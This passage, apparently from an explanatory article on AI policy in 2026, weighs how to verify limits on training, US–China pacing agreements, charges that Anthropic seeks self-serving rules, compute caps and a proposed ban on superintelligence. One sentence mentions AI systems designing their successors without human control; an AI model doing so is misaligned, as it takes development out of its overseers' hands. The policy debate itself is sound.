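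Limits on the size of training runs are relatively easy to check, because large runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can measure. A waiting period before a company uses a trained model is harder to check. Staff can copy the model file in minutes, so inspectors would need access to the company's internal records. Safety thresholds are harder still, because experts disagree about which tests show that a model is safe.

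### China's reasons for suspicion

American developers are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average. If everyone paused today, China would remain behind for as long as the pause lasted. Chinese officials have long described American chip export restrictions as an attempt to hold their country back, and the 2026 proposals could strengthen that view. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

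Countries have accepted an inferior position in a treaty before, but not permanently. In 1922 Japan agreed to keep its battleship fleet to three fifths the size of the American or British fleet. The treaty halted a costly naval race for over a decade, but many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would withdraw.

The United States could offer China an agreement that doesn't keep it behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the firm that is behind goes at full speed until it draws level, and only then do both hold back. A similar agreement would require little of China at first, but the United States would have to give up its lead, which few American politicians would accept. A narrower agreement, such as one to keep AI systems from designing their successors without human control, might be easier to reach because it would protect both countries from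 the same accident.

Lifland wants the United States to pause its AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious about slowing down, and then to negotiate a long slowdown. If the talks failed and China kept racing, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing to China. The pause would use up part of the lead that gives the United States its bargaining power. But Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead, so the United States could not achieve this if it slowed down by itself.

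Amodei relies more on domestic measures. He thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and supports three bills that, according to thezvi, would help restrain China in other ways. This approach is hard to combine with a joint slowdown, because tighter chip controls could lengthen the lead and allow a longer American slowdown, but they also give China more reason to suspect that any joint slowdown is a trap.

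### Who gains from the rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. Critics from other camps have since made similar charges. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the market when he made them and already did the testing he wanted the government to require of others. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that such rules would let the leading companies "close the club behind them".

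How heavily a law would burden smaller developers depends on its rules. If tests, audits and evaluators cost each frontier developer $20 million a year, that would be about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's spending on computing, but 10 per cent of the budget of a newcomer with $200 million. That newcomer could not train a frontier model, however, so a law limited to frontier models would not apply to it. The burden would fall on a company that had raised enough money to approach the frontier but had no experience with regulators.

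A waiting period for the strongest new models holds back the leaders while followers continue to catch up. A leading company that wanted only to protect its position would therefore have little reason to ask for one, unless it expected to lose its lead soon or thought the proposal would never become law.

The companies' lobbying is better evidence of their aims than their essays. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research organization, says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, which the industry drafted in October. Common Dreams reports that this bill would override some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei's outline of 30 November is much stricter on both points. He has promised to make passing such a law one of his top priorities, but Bullock doesn't expect Anthropic to follow through. Bullock suggests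 that someone write the bill Amodei describes and ask whether the company supports it.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but doesn't address how to control the officials who could switch it off. A government that can block any model could use that power against a company it dislikes, and the Defense Department had already barred Anthropic as a supplier over its limits on military use. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of measuring AI risk is still too weak, but he supports giving the government the power to block models rather than leaving each company to weigh the public's risk against its own profit.

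Karpf instead proposes enforcing existing law more firmly. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who believes the agency could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Firmer enforcement would not require the industry's help in writing new rules, but it would mostly punish harm after it happened and would not slow every developer at once.

### Calls for a ban

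Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think pacing is far too weak. Sanders compared it to easing off the accelerator while driving toward a cliff, instead of braking. In September 2026, the two introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and halt advanced AI development until the federal government had comprehensive rules in place, Common Dreams reports.

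Some safety researchers share part of this criticism. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case, because nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. Companies might then continue as before, but with official approval.

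The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. Such a cap is close to the common rule in Gan's model, and regulators could apply it without deciding whether a particular model is safe. But the cap would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research, and regulators would have to keep lowering it. If training costs halve every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib report, a company under a fixed cap could train twice as many models of a given strength after eight months.

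A ban on superintelligence also needs a definition that works before anyone has built such a system. Today's models outperform most people at some intellectual tasks and make elementary mistakes in others, so lawmakers would have to decide which abilities count. OpenAI's proposed limits have the same problem. The temporary halt in the Sanders and Casar bill would postpone the problem by stopping all advanced development.

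Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states might build AI first, but this applies only if those states don't pause too. In January 2026 he had agreed with Hassabis that he would favour a pause if all competitors joined. In his November essay he also argues against stopping because of AI's benefits and because he believes companies can build it safely. Those reasons would apply to a worldwide pause too. thezvi wants him to say plainly whether he would support one.

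*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American legislation on AI has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill. Trump has dismissed such calls, and Congress can override his veto only with two thirds of the votes in each house. Passing a law to limit the speed of AI development before he leaves office in January 2029 will therefore require either his consent or the votes of many Republicans.
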